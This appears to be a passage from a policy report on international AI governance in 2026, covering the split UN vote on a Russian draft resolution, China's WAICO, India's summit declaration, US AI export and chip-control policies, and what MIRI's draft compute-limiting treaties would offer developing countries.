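The European objection makes most sense in light of the 2025 negotiations on the Dialogue, when governments dropped a plan to negotiate an AI governance resolution and settled for a summary by the Co-Chairs. Russia's draft brought back a text on the Dialogue's results that governments would vote on. The "earlier commitment" is probably the 2025 compromise, and the separate process is probably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. If so, the European Union was defending a deal that it had liked and that the G77 had accepted reluctantly.

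According to RAPSI, Chumakov said that Russia removed the most contested passages from the text during the talks. He said other delegations had accused Russia of starting a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the Co-Chairs' summary and giving too much attention to open-source technology. The complaint about selective quotation is serious because a resolution that repeats the three sentences one side likes from an 18-page summary gives them a standing that the rest of the summary lacks.

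The changes did not satisfy the United States. Its complaint about favoured technologies was probably aimed at whatever language on open source remained. When governments promote models that anyone can download, they help the companies that publish them more than those that sell access to closed models. A ministry that fears losing access to a supplier's model could reasonably prefer open ones. But at the UN's digital review in December 2025, the European Union had also argued for language that favours no single technology.

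The British argument is partly circular, because the countries that voted against the draft are the ones that prevented consensus. It still matters at the UN, because the Assembly had adopted the two general AI resolutions of 2024 and the resolution that founded the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote.

Chumakov dismissed the procedural objections as pretexts. In his view, some states did not want the text to give priority to helping developing countries or to express concern about the concentration of technology. He told Sputnik that the draft's supporters do not want a few governments and companies to decide how they develop digitally. He may be right about some delegations, since a government that dislikes a paragraph on technology transfer can object to the timing instead of saying so.

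However, two earlier votes count against his account as a general explanation. In February 2026 most American allies in Europe and Asia voted to appoint the Scientific Panel despite the objections of the United States, so they did not object to the Panel itself. In the autumn of 2025 only Argentina and the United States opposed the same committee's text on digital technology for sustainable development, and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations voting record. Western governments can evidently support digital help for poorer countries when they are comfortable with the rest of the text. The review of the Compact will test their sincerity, because they will no longer be able to object to the timing.

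### How the Group of 77 split

The Russian draft covered much of what the G77 asks for, but the group did not vote as a bloc. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026), which cites the TASS news agency. Paraguay voted against and Zambia abstained. Mexico, a developing country that left the G77 in 1994, also voted in favour.

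At most 76 G77 members, or 57 per cent of those with a vote, supported the draft. The group has 134 members, but Palestine has no vote in the Assembly, which leaves 133. At least three of the 79 votes in favour came from outside the group, from Mexico and the sponsors Russia and Belarus. At least 57 G77 members therefore abstained, voted against or had no recorded vote. Russia's mission described the supporters as a majority of the states interested in developing their own digital capabilities. They may have been a majority of the G77, but at most a narrow one.

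Paraguay was probably not the only G77 member to vote against the draft. If all 27 European Union members voted with Ireland, the opponents that EconoTimes names account for 36 of the 57 "no" votes, which leaves 21 others. The UN has 60 voting members outside the G77, and three of them supported the draft. If Paraguay was the only G77 member to vote "no", then 56 of the remaining 57 countries outside the group must also have voted "no". Those 57 include Türkiye and several former Soviet republics that often avoid taking sides between Russia and the West.

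Individual countries gave reasons that had little in common. Zambia abstained, saying that developing and least developed countries had no secured funds to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Its own experts might therefore be unable to attend. The G77 had been asking about this money since at least April. The amount needed is small by the standards of AI finance. At an assumed $5,000 per person, two specialists from each of 40 poor countries could attend the New York meeting for about $400,000. Zambia had sponsored both the American and the Chinese drafts in 2024, so it is unlikely to have abstained over doubts about capacity building.

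Mexico supported the draft but called for respect for the mandates that the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue. This concern is close to the European one about process, but Mexico drew the opposite conclusion. A government that agrees with a text's aims can respond to a procedural flaw by stating a reservation instead of voting "no".

Paraguay's vote fits its record, since it was the only country to join the United States in opposing the Panel's appointment. It belongs to a small group of Latin American governments that want the UN to do less. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Argentina, another G77 member, told the Second Committee in 2025 that the UN's central mission is peace and security and that everything else is complementary. A government with this view can want AI training and data centres but prefer to get them through companies or bilateral deals.

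Cuba wants to help write the rules as well as use the technology. Because it has been under an American embargo for more than sixty years, it also has an unusually strong interest in any UN language against withholding access to technology. Egypt, Iran and Qatar, like Cuba, were among the first sponsors of the 2024 General Assembly draft, and they voted for the Russian text too. Their needs were very different. Qatar can buy advanced chips if the United States licenses the sale, while sanctions keep Iran out of that market almost entirely.

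India's vote is perhaps the most significant, because India voted with China, its main regional rival, and against the United States and Japan, its close technology partners. India has a large software industry and had hosted the AI Impact Summit in February. Its support suggests that the draft appealed well beyond the states that usually vote with Russia.

### Limits on AI that developing countries have supported

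Neither the Russian mission's summary of the draft nor EconoTimes' account of it mentions a limit on advanced AI. The vote therefore does not show whether India, Brazil or Zambia would accept a cap on training runs. The closest evidence comes from votes on military AI, which the Russian draft excludes.

One such text addresses the risks of building AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9 in December 2025, the United Nations reported. Russia, France and Israel voted against, as did the G77 members Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and North Korea.

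Most developing countries will evidently support restraint on at least one dangerous use of AI. But that restraint applies to the nine states with nuclear weapons and requires nothing of a country like Mexico. A cap on training runs would apply to everyone, including Indian or Brazilian companies that hope to build large models one day. A treaty would require a bargain closer to Pakistan's position at the General Assembly in September, that slowing frontier AI must not turn into gatekeeping.

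The same series of votes shows how selective the major powers are. The United States opposed the nuclear text and another on military AI, which it warned could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia also voted against both. A year later, it asked the Assembly to confirm the UN's central place in AI discussions, but only for civilian uses, where it had much less to lose.

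### The contrast with 2024

| Text | Date | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/311 on capacity building, led by China | July 2024 | None (no vote) |
| Resolution 79/325 on the Panel and the Dialogue | August 2025 | None (no vote) |
| Digital technology for sustainable development (committee) | Autumn 2025 | 2 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | December 2025 | 9 |
| Appointment of the Scientific Panel | February 2026 | 2 |
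| Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue (committee) | November 2026 | 57 |

Recorded votes were common in the committee. It took them on 12 of the 13 texts in the same press release, and on nine of the 12 in another release dated 24 November, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). The United States now objects, often with very few allies, to many development texts that used to pass with little dispute. A draft on sand and dust storms, for example, drew only three votes against. The 57 votes against the Russian AI draft therefore need another explanation.

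Russia's sponsorship probably put off some governments after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but this is unlikely to be the whole reason for the divided vote. On the day in August 2025 when the Assembly set up the Panel, it also voted on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics whose largest member is Russia. The Swiss foreign ministry's record, EDA's *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 79. UNO GV* (2025), gives 114 votes in favour, one against and 19 abstentions. Ten days later the equivalent text on the African Union passed by 169 to one with no abstentions. The connection with Russia reduced support for the first text but produced almost no opposition.

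The AI texts had also changed subject. In 2024 the Assembly dealt with aims, such as training and narrowing divides, which rich countries could endorse without spending anything. The Russian draft of 2026 dealt with the UN's own AI bodies, just as governments were preparing to negotiate over them. A United Nations record lists Canada, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand and Norway among the countries that added their names to the Chinese draft in 2024, but all five opposed the Russian one. They may still support capacity building, though the 2024 consensus does not prove that they would ever have paid for it, since that resolution set no particular sum for them to contribute.

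The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland were on the losing side. They include most of the traditional aid donors and are home to most of the companies outside China that own advanced AI. This is a practical problem for the G77, because developing countries and Russia can outvote these opponents, but a resolution calling for technology transfer still depends on them for much of the technology. Among the draft's known supporters, only China could offer advanced AI of its own on a comparable scale.

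## AI cooperation offered outside UN negotiations

Developing countries can get AI without a UN vote by joining a new Chinese-led organisation, downloading Chinese models, working with India or buying American systems. These offers affect what a future treaty would have to promise, because a government will compare the treaty's benefits with what it could get without signing. Access to a capable model is a weak reason to accept limits if a government can already download a similar one free of charge, but a treaty that supplies advanced chips could be very valuable to a government that cannot buy them at any price.

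### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) confirms the number and describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European research institute CEIAS, places all 29 in the Global South, a loose description since the group includes Russia and Belarus.

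Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). The total had reached 38 by mid-August. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was the first member to do so and that it would push to get the organisation operating. WAICO had barely begun to work in late 2026.

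The agreement gives WAICO two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Each member has one vote in the Council. Members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, decide by a two-thirds majority, as Anna Sytnik, a Russian member of a BRICS expert council, explains in Kommersant. WAICO has 38 members, so 26 could outvote the other 12, and China has no veto. WAICO covers only civilian uses of AI, as do the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue.

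WAICO's first priority is capacity building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, Xinhua reported in July. It will also match countries that need something with countries that can supply it, and encourage members to build open-source projects together. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. This could matter more than the training, because if a health ministry adopts data formats that Chinese companies helped to write, Chinese products will fit its systems with less work than competitors' products.

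China has offered few figures. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, on top of the courses in China's 2024 action plan. Split equally among the G77's 134 members, that is about seven places per country per year, which is useful for a small regulator but not enough to staff a national computing centre. Xinhua's summary of the agreement covers WAICO's purposes, structure, voting rules and membership, but mentions no budget, compulsory contributions or computing power.

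China also asks members for few written commitments. Xinhua reports that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with others and brings no "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. This is the most important part of the offer for anyone designing a treaty that limits AI training runs. Members can get training and contacts without giving up any future option, so such a treaty would have to offer them something better in return for restraint.

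Critics and supporters disagree mostly about influence. RCC welcomed WAICO as a step towards balanced rules that take account of countries still building their digital capacity. Sytnik, whose own country is a member, is more doubtful because most states take part in discussing AI rules while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. Equal votes in WAICO do not change that, and she asks whether it will give the Global South technological weight or just widen China's sphere of influence. Magliveras suggests that if WAICO produced its own binding principles, the UN could hardly leave it out of talks on AI rules. Members of the G77 could then find that they had already settled part of their UN position in WAICO.

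### Chinese open-weight models

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models. These weights are more valuable than WAICO's seminars, and governments can get them without joining anything. In July 2026, the week WAICO's founders signed the agreement, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a headline carried by MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

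Running a model costs money even if downloading it is free. A model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, have to fit in the chips' memory. At one byte each, Kimi K3's parameters take up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a ministry would need 35 chips to load one copy. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier for a small national centre, that is $1.4 million before electricity and staff. Compression can roughly halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 32 billion parameters fits on one chip and is large enough for many public services.

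In Singapore, a capable public team has used such models without tying itself to one supplier. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, builds SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. It based earlier versions on open models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. The team could switch base models because it kept its own language data and tests. A country without such a team would have to accept whichever model its contractor chose.

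The licences for these models usually impose few conditions, and some allow almost any use. The companies gain users, reputation and sometimes customers for their paid cloud services. China gains too, because engineers who learn on Chinese models may keep using them.

A university in Accra could keep using its copy of Kimi K3 whatever Moonshot did, but if Moonshot stopped publishing new models, the copy would fall well behind within a year or two. The university would also have no say in the training data or the political limits that Chinese law places on a model's answers, and would have to find and correct any problems itself. American companies publish weights too, and the same list of headlines in MITSMR Middle East includes the first open-weight model from one of them, the start-up Thinking Machines.

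### India's summit and the New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, with about 118 countries taking part. The summit produced a set of principles, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which both the United States and China endorsed, according to Fortune (2026). The two countries agreed on less at the UN later that year, though the Declaration is not binding.

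News reports give different numbers of signatories, mostly because the list grew and some outlets counted organisations as countries. At the close of the summit, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the total as 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which together make the 88 in most headlines. Daily Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* lists the European Union and IFAD, the UN's fund for farming, among the endorsers. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) listed 89 countries and the European Union. Adding IFAD gives the 91 countries and organisations reported by Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site.

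The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI comes closest to the G77's demands. It is a voluntary framework for wider and more affordable access to "foundational AI resources", such as computing power, data and models. The official description that Daily Pioneer quotes names no supplier, quantity or date. Zambia's government could cite the Charter when asking for computing time, but suppliers could refuse without breaking a commitment.

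Fortune judged the summit week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and reported that many people had hoped for a way to keep AI's benefits from concentrating in a handful of American and Chinese companies. Most of the headline sum of about $200 billion was investment in India itself, so other developing countries would gain only indirectly, for example if Indian data centres later sold them cheaper services.

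Progress since February is hard to judge because the Declaration contained so few commitments. The $3 billion UN fund that Guterres promoted in New Delhi was still a proposal in November. India does have working programmes that others could copy or join. Its national AI mission rents about 38,000 chips to Indian researchers and start-ups at a subsidised rate of around 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour, well below the $2.50 assumed earlier for a commercial rental. Foreign users do not get that price. India has more experience exporting open-source public software. Several countries, including Ethiopia, Morocco and the Philippines, have built their own identity systems with MOSIP, a system developed in Bangalore. MOSIP is not an AI system, but it is an example of technology transfer in which the recipient can keep, inspect and change the code.

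India asks for no formal commitment in return. It gains contacts for its software companies and standing as a spokesman for developing countries. Depending on India is less risky than depending on the United States or China, partly because India has less to withhold. India itself relies on American chips, and during the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains.

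### American packages for export

The United States sells AI to developing countries and has started to organise those sales through a programme now called the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current term for all AI. The programme carries out an order President Trump signed in July 2025 to promote exports of American AI. It had attracted 78 applications by July 2026, about three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel of the Commerce Department called it "a race America has to win".

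On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia, the groups of companies that may sell under the programme. Each had to offer every layer of an AI system, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American commercial diplomats will present these packages to foreign governments as a "menu". The chosen packages get faster export control reviews, priority in contacts between governments and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering a full package.

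The software company Salesforce leads one of the 33. Its package runs on its own cloud platform, on American infrastructure, and uses its own models as well as other companies'. A ministry that bought it would get working AI agents quickly, without hiring engineers or building a data centre, but would not own the models or the machines. If it stopped paying, it would keep its data and what its staff had learned.

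Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presents the United States as "the global leader in trusted SI", and buyers do get strong products with a support contract. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn that the export programme could approve deals that industry would pursue anyway, and they want the administration to use it for economic statecraft. Their concern is American strategy, but the criticism also applies to the poorest countries. Companies will sell to Indonesia without encouragement but will not build in Chad unless someone covers the losses, and federal financing usually means loans, guarantees or insurance, not grants. Officials have also said that the Commerce and State departments lack the staff for this commercial diplomacy, and the shortage is likely to favour large customers.

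### American limits on chips

The Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips the same day it named the exporters. It did so through a 132-page interim final rule, which let it skip the usual public comment period. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes two main changes.

The rule adds restrictions on chips for data centres in the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. It also aims to stop companies based in these countries from training advanced models on American chips elsewhere, so data centres and chip exporters must check who owns their customers. The embargo list has long included some of the world's poorest countries, such as Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These poorer countries are unlikely to train a frontier model, but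 the rule, written mainly with China in mind, still makes it harder for them to build even a modest data centre.

The rule also requires new licences for advanced AI chips sold to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere. Companies with sales under way have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. All five countries belong to the G77, and none is under an arms embargo.

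| Position in late 2026 | Countries | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | More than 20 under arms embargo, including Cuba, Iran and Sudan | Little prospect of a licence for advanced chips |
| Newly licensed | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | A licence for each sale, with checks on the buyer |
| Courted | Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates, and partners in Pax Silica | Security guarantees, investment and political alignment |

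The concern about diversion is reasonable. If chips sold to Malaysia end up in China, the control on China fails, and American officials have worried about South-East Asian routes for years. But the rule also burdens honest buyers. A university in São Paulo that wants 50 chips now depends on a decision in Washington and has no say in the rule. The timing also had much to do with American politics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. In early 2025 the Biden administration had issued a different scheme that capped chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it within months, so the rules have changed faster than a data centre can be built.

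The two policies announced on 16 November also work together. An Indonesian buyer needs a licence to buy chips separately, while a consortium from the official menu gets a faster review. This gives a buyer that wants only the hardware a reason to take the whole American package. The rule could therefore help sell these packages, although the Commerce Department did not present it that way.

*US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the State Department also launched a programme in August to speed up the exchange of AI-related goods with allies. The same month, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a letter that American officials were drafting to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Xinhua had promised a month earlier that WAICO's members could work with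 anyone. China charges nothing for WAICO membership, but countries that join could lose access to American chips if Washington enforces the choice.

Brazil and Indonesia are the clearest cases. Both signed the WAICO agreement in July and were on the list for new licences in November. This does not prove punishment, since Singapore and Malaysia are on the list mainly because so many chips pass through them. Iran and Sudan, which joined two weeks after Brazil and Indonesia, had little to lose because the United States already barred them from advanced chips.

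### What a recipient can keep

The offers differ most in what a country would still have if the supplier withdrew.

| Offer | What the recipient gets | What the supplier wants | What remains if the supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Training, contacts, joint projects | Members, support for Chinese views on AI rules | Trained staff |
| Chinese open-weight models | A copy of the model | Users, reputation, cloud customers | The model, without updates |
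| New Delhi Declaration | Principles to cite, voluntary sharing | Diplomatic standing for India | Whatever partners have already shared |
| American export package | Use of a complete service | Payment, loyalty to American suppliers | Data and experience |
| American chips | Hardware, or time on it | Payment, checks on users, often political support | The machines, if the recipient owns them |

No supplier offers everything in the last column. A country that wants some independence has to combine offers, for example by running a Chinese model on American chips with staff who trained in several places. This takes engineers who understand each part and a government that both China and the United States are willing to sell to.

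### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has done this on a larger scale than almost any other member of the G77, and companies have published figures for part of it. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up computing capacity in the country equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips and had received American licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 is an older model with about a third of the H100's speed, so these come to roughly 7,000 and 19,000 H100-equivalents. The installed capacity alone is about 35 times that of the 200-chip centre that an equal share of the UN fund might buy. Microsoft put its spending in the country at $7.3 billion between 2023 and the end of 2025, including $1.5 billion for a stake in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

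Most of this cooperation provides access rather than ownership. The chips are in the Emirates, but Microsoft runs them and sells customers access to them. In return, the Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its holdings in Chinese companies. In 2025 the Emirates' government promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those that American companies build in the Emirates. Politics also played a part. According to another headline in MITSMR Middle East, Washington relaxed its chip controls for the Emirates in July 2026 after they supported it in the conflict with Iran.

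In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning system with 32 billion parameters. They built it on a version of Qwen, a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran it on chips from Cerebras, an American company. Alibaba received no payment for the weights and imposed no political conditions. A few months later the university released a successor based on its own 70-billion-parameter model instead of Qwen.

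Ethiopia could download the same Qwen model today and run it on a single H100 chip, but it could not offer the US government data centres in the United States in exchange for thousands more of those chips.

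## What the MIRI draft agreement offers developing countries

Two draft treaties would let Ethiopia keep using that Qwen model but would limit how much further anyone could train it. Both come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Both specify, with numbers and deadlines, what countries must stop doing. The benefits they offer are mostly permission to keep using AI.

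### Two related texts

The older text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member state has a vote. Its drafters write that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well, and that their numbers are guesses.

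In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps most of the limits but gives the United States and China nearly all the power and much of the work of checking compliance. A technical body coordinates the rest. The fifteen articles, called the MIRI agreement below, are in an appendix with notes on each. In July 2026, a conference on safe and ethical AI published the main text (Scher and colleagues, 2026) without the appendices, so that version does not include the articles.

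Both drafts define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that before training a model, so the drafts limit arithmetic operations, chips and research projects, which inspectors can count or observe.

### The limits

Both texts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. They cap post-training, the further training of an existing model, at 10²³ FLOP. Developers must report runs above 10²² FLOP before they start, hand over the training code and let inspectors see the data. They don't need permission for smaller runs.

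The main ceiling is slightly below the computation used to train models that were near the frontier in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues explain that the lower ceiling is a response to open weights. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall the released weights, but they can try to stop anyone from greatly improving those models.

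The rules on hardware would affect more countries. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site under continuous monitoring. A government would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours.

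A 200-chip national centre would be well above this limit. Under the MIRI team's plan for carrying out the agreement, clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger, secured sites, and their owners would use them remotely. The plan has no exception for a country whose only chips are in one small centre. Inspectors might accept the centre as the country's declared site, but the government would have no right to insist on it.

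The two texts differ more on research. The book's treaty restricts any improvement in frontier methods that makes AI cheaper to develop or run, as well as "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". A university in Dakar with a few gaming graphics cards needs such methods. The MIRI agreement restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, which leaves more room for work on cheap, specialised systems. Both texts restrict the design of more efficient AI chips, and both would have officials decide which restricted projects to monitor and which to ban.

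### A national language model under the limits

Suppose a ministry wants a model that works well in the country's main language. Its engineers download an open model with 70 billion parameters and continue its training on local text. Developers usually estimate the computation as six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. For 10 billion tokens this gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

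The table shows the effect of more text. It uses the drafts' figure for an H100, 990 trillion operations per second, and assumes the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed.

| Local text | Computation | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 200 H100s | Treatment in both drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8 days | 15 hours | No report or approval |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP | 77 days | 6 days | Report, approval and monitoring |
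| 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP | About 2 years | 61 days | Banned |

The ministry could thus run the smallest job on 16 chips in its own building without dealing with an inspector. At the same speed, those chips would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and the ban at 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume a faster number format and 50 per cent utilisation. On either estimate, a small cluster could easily reach the reporting threshold, but reaching the main ban would be impractical.

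For this model, the reporting threshold is about 24 billion tokens, and further training is banned above about 238 billion. Wolof, Hausa and many other African languages have far less than 24 billion tokens of text online, so the limits would hardly affect a ministry working with them. Engineers working in Indonesian, Hindi or Portuguese could collect several hundred billion tokens and exceed the limit on training. They could stay below it by adapting a smaller model, though it would usually be less capable. A model with 7 billion parameters can be trained on ten times as much text with the same computation.

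A country that trained a new model instead could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The 200-chip centre could do that in five months, so the ban on larger training runs would limit the country before its hardware did.

Developers also improve a model's reasoning by letting it attempt many problems and rewarding the successes. Both drafts count this as training, so it uses up the allowance too. A team training a model to solve mathematics problems in Swahili could therefore reach the limit even though little Swahili text exists.

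According to MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement, the 100-billion-token job would need approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, so either country could stop a Brazilian project. The developers could use only training techniques on an approved list. Under the book's treaty, the job would be approved automatically if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend that period any number of times, but the applicant could appeal against excessive delay.

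### The benefit clauses

The benefits are scattered through the two texts, and some of them appear only in the supporting arguments.

| Benefit | Where | Operative words | What a member could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI | Preamble of both | "preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems" | Nothing specific |
| AI chips | Article VI of both | "presumption of approval" for sales between members | Permission to buy, unless officials find a reason to refuse |
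| Specialised research | Article VIII of the MIRI agreement | "permitted and encouraged" | Freedom to do it, without funding |
| Exemptions from training limits | Article IV of both | "specific carveouts" in the book's treaty | A decision on its request |
| Capacity building | Article III of the book's treaty | "the option of making voluntary contributions" | Whatever donors choose to give |
| AI infrastructure | Main text by Scher and colleagues, outside the articles | "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" | Nothing, because no article promises it |

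The word "preserve" suits countries that already have AI. A bank in São Paulo could keep using its chatbot, and a hospital could keep its scanning software. People who are still offline have little access to preserve, and neither preamble commits anyone to connect them or to lower the price of a service they cannot afford.

The clause on chips could help Brazil and Indonesia, for which a presumption of approval would be a clear improvement on the new American licences. However, the presumption applies only to the treaty's own officials. Neither text requires members to give up their national export controls, so the United States could join and still refuse a licence. The clause also does not oblige Nvidia to sell chips, and it provides no money to buy them.

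The MIRI agreement's article on research encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks. A university in Nairobi could cite it to defend a malaria diagnosis project against an overcautious inspector. The book's treaty goes further by exempting some training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as medical technology, if two thirds of the agency's council vote for the exemption.

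Only the book's treaty mentions capacity building. Members would fund the agency through assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares based on the UN's scale, but capacity building would rely on voluntary contributions. Training would therefore lack the yearly funding that inspectors receive and would depend on donors' willingness and budgets, as it largely does at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The voluntary clause also covers AI safety research, so it would allow a rich country to give its entire voluntary contribution to a laboratory in California.

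The wording on capacity building is quite broad, covering the "beneficial uses of safe AI", sites for testing it, good practices, information sharing and joint activities. But the capacity building is loosely modelled on a network of centres that train people in nuclear security, and a country that copied that model closely would train more inspectors than engineers.

Neither the book's treaty nor the MIRI agreement would charge poor countries much for its central body. The smallest UN assessment is 0.001 per cent of the budget. If we assume the agency in the book's treaty would cost $500 million a year, a country assessed at that rate would pay $5,000 a year, unless the agency's council set a higher minimum. Under the MIRI agreement only council members pay, so most countries would owe nothing.

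Domestic enforcement would cost more. Under both texts, each government must create or empower an agency to keep in touch with AI researchers, explain which work is prohibited and punish violations. Ten officials at $50,000 a year would cost $500,000 annually, a hundred times the smallest assessment. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI acknowledges that small states are the most likely to hesitate because of costs, and says richer members should support lower-income countries "with technical assistance and cost-sharing". It also describes access to the coalition's computing clusters, for socially beneficial uses, as a natural "carrot". These are the team's most concrete offers to poorer countries, but none is in the fifteen articles.

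In an appendix on how countries might reach an agreement in stages, Scher and colleagues also describe governments pooling resources so that a country could benefit from advances in AI without paying for a fully independent programme. Such a pool could resemble UNCTAD's CERN-style facility. But they present the stages as a hypothetical scenario and do not specify a budget, host or access rules for the pool.

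Both texts also rule out one of the G77's requests, fair access to foundation models. Under Article XIII, members "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. This is for security, since officials would be testing other countries' models and could leak them. But under the book's treaty, a ministry that trained its language model in a reported run would have to give the agency a copy on request, and would get no right to use anyone else's model in return.

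### Who would decide

| | MIRI agreement | Book's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | The United States and China at first; the council can add members | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by region |
| Council decisions | Consensus | Mostly by majority, one vote each |
| Meeting of all members | Review conference every three years | At least once a year, with power over policy and the budget |
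| Amendments | The council alone | No member may object |

Under the MIRI agreement, an ordinary member could recommend an amendment, which the council would have to consider but could decline to adopt. The council could invite selected countries to join its debates but not to vote. Every member would send a representative to the division that handles restricted research, but the United States and China could each veto the division's decisions.

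Scher and colleagues justify this by saying that it reflects where power over AI already lies, and that a small body can change the rules quickly. They expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI may get seats. That might help India, or the Netherlands, which makes chip-printing machines, but it offers little to Zambia. MIRI later wrote that the council would consist of the two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately".

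The book's treaty would give developing countries much more influence. It leaves the distribution of the ten elected seats to an unwritten annex. If the distribution followed the Security Council's pattern, Africa and Asia would have five of these seats and Latin America and the Caribbean two. With China, those seven would hold eight of the 15 seats, a bare majority. They could approve an inspection or change a training threshold if they voted together, though one of the Asian seats might go to Japan. They would still need two more votes to approve an exemption.

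If the G77 countries joined the treaty, they could outvote all the other members at the yearly meeting. They might use those votes to put training into the regular budget. Donors could then object that the treaty treats capacity building as voluntary, and changing that wording would require every member's consent. The same rule would protect a small country from an amendment that increased its obligations.

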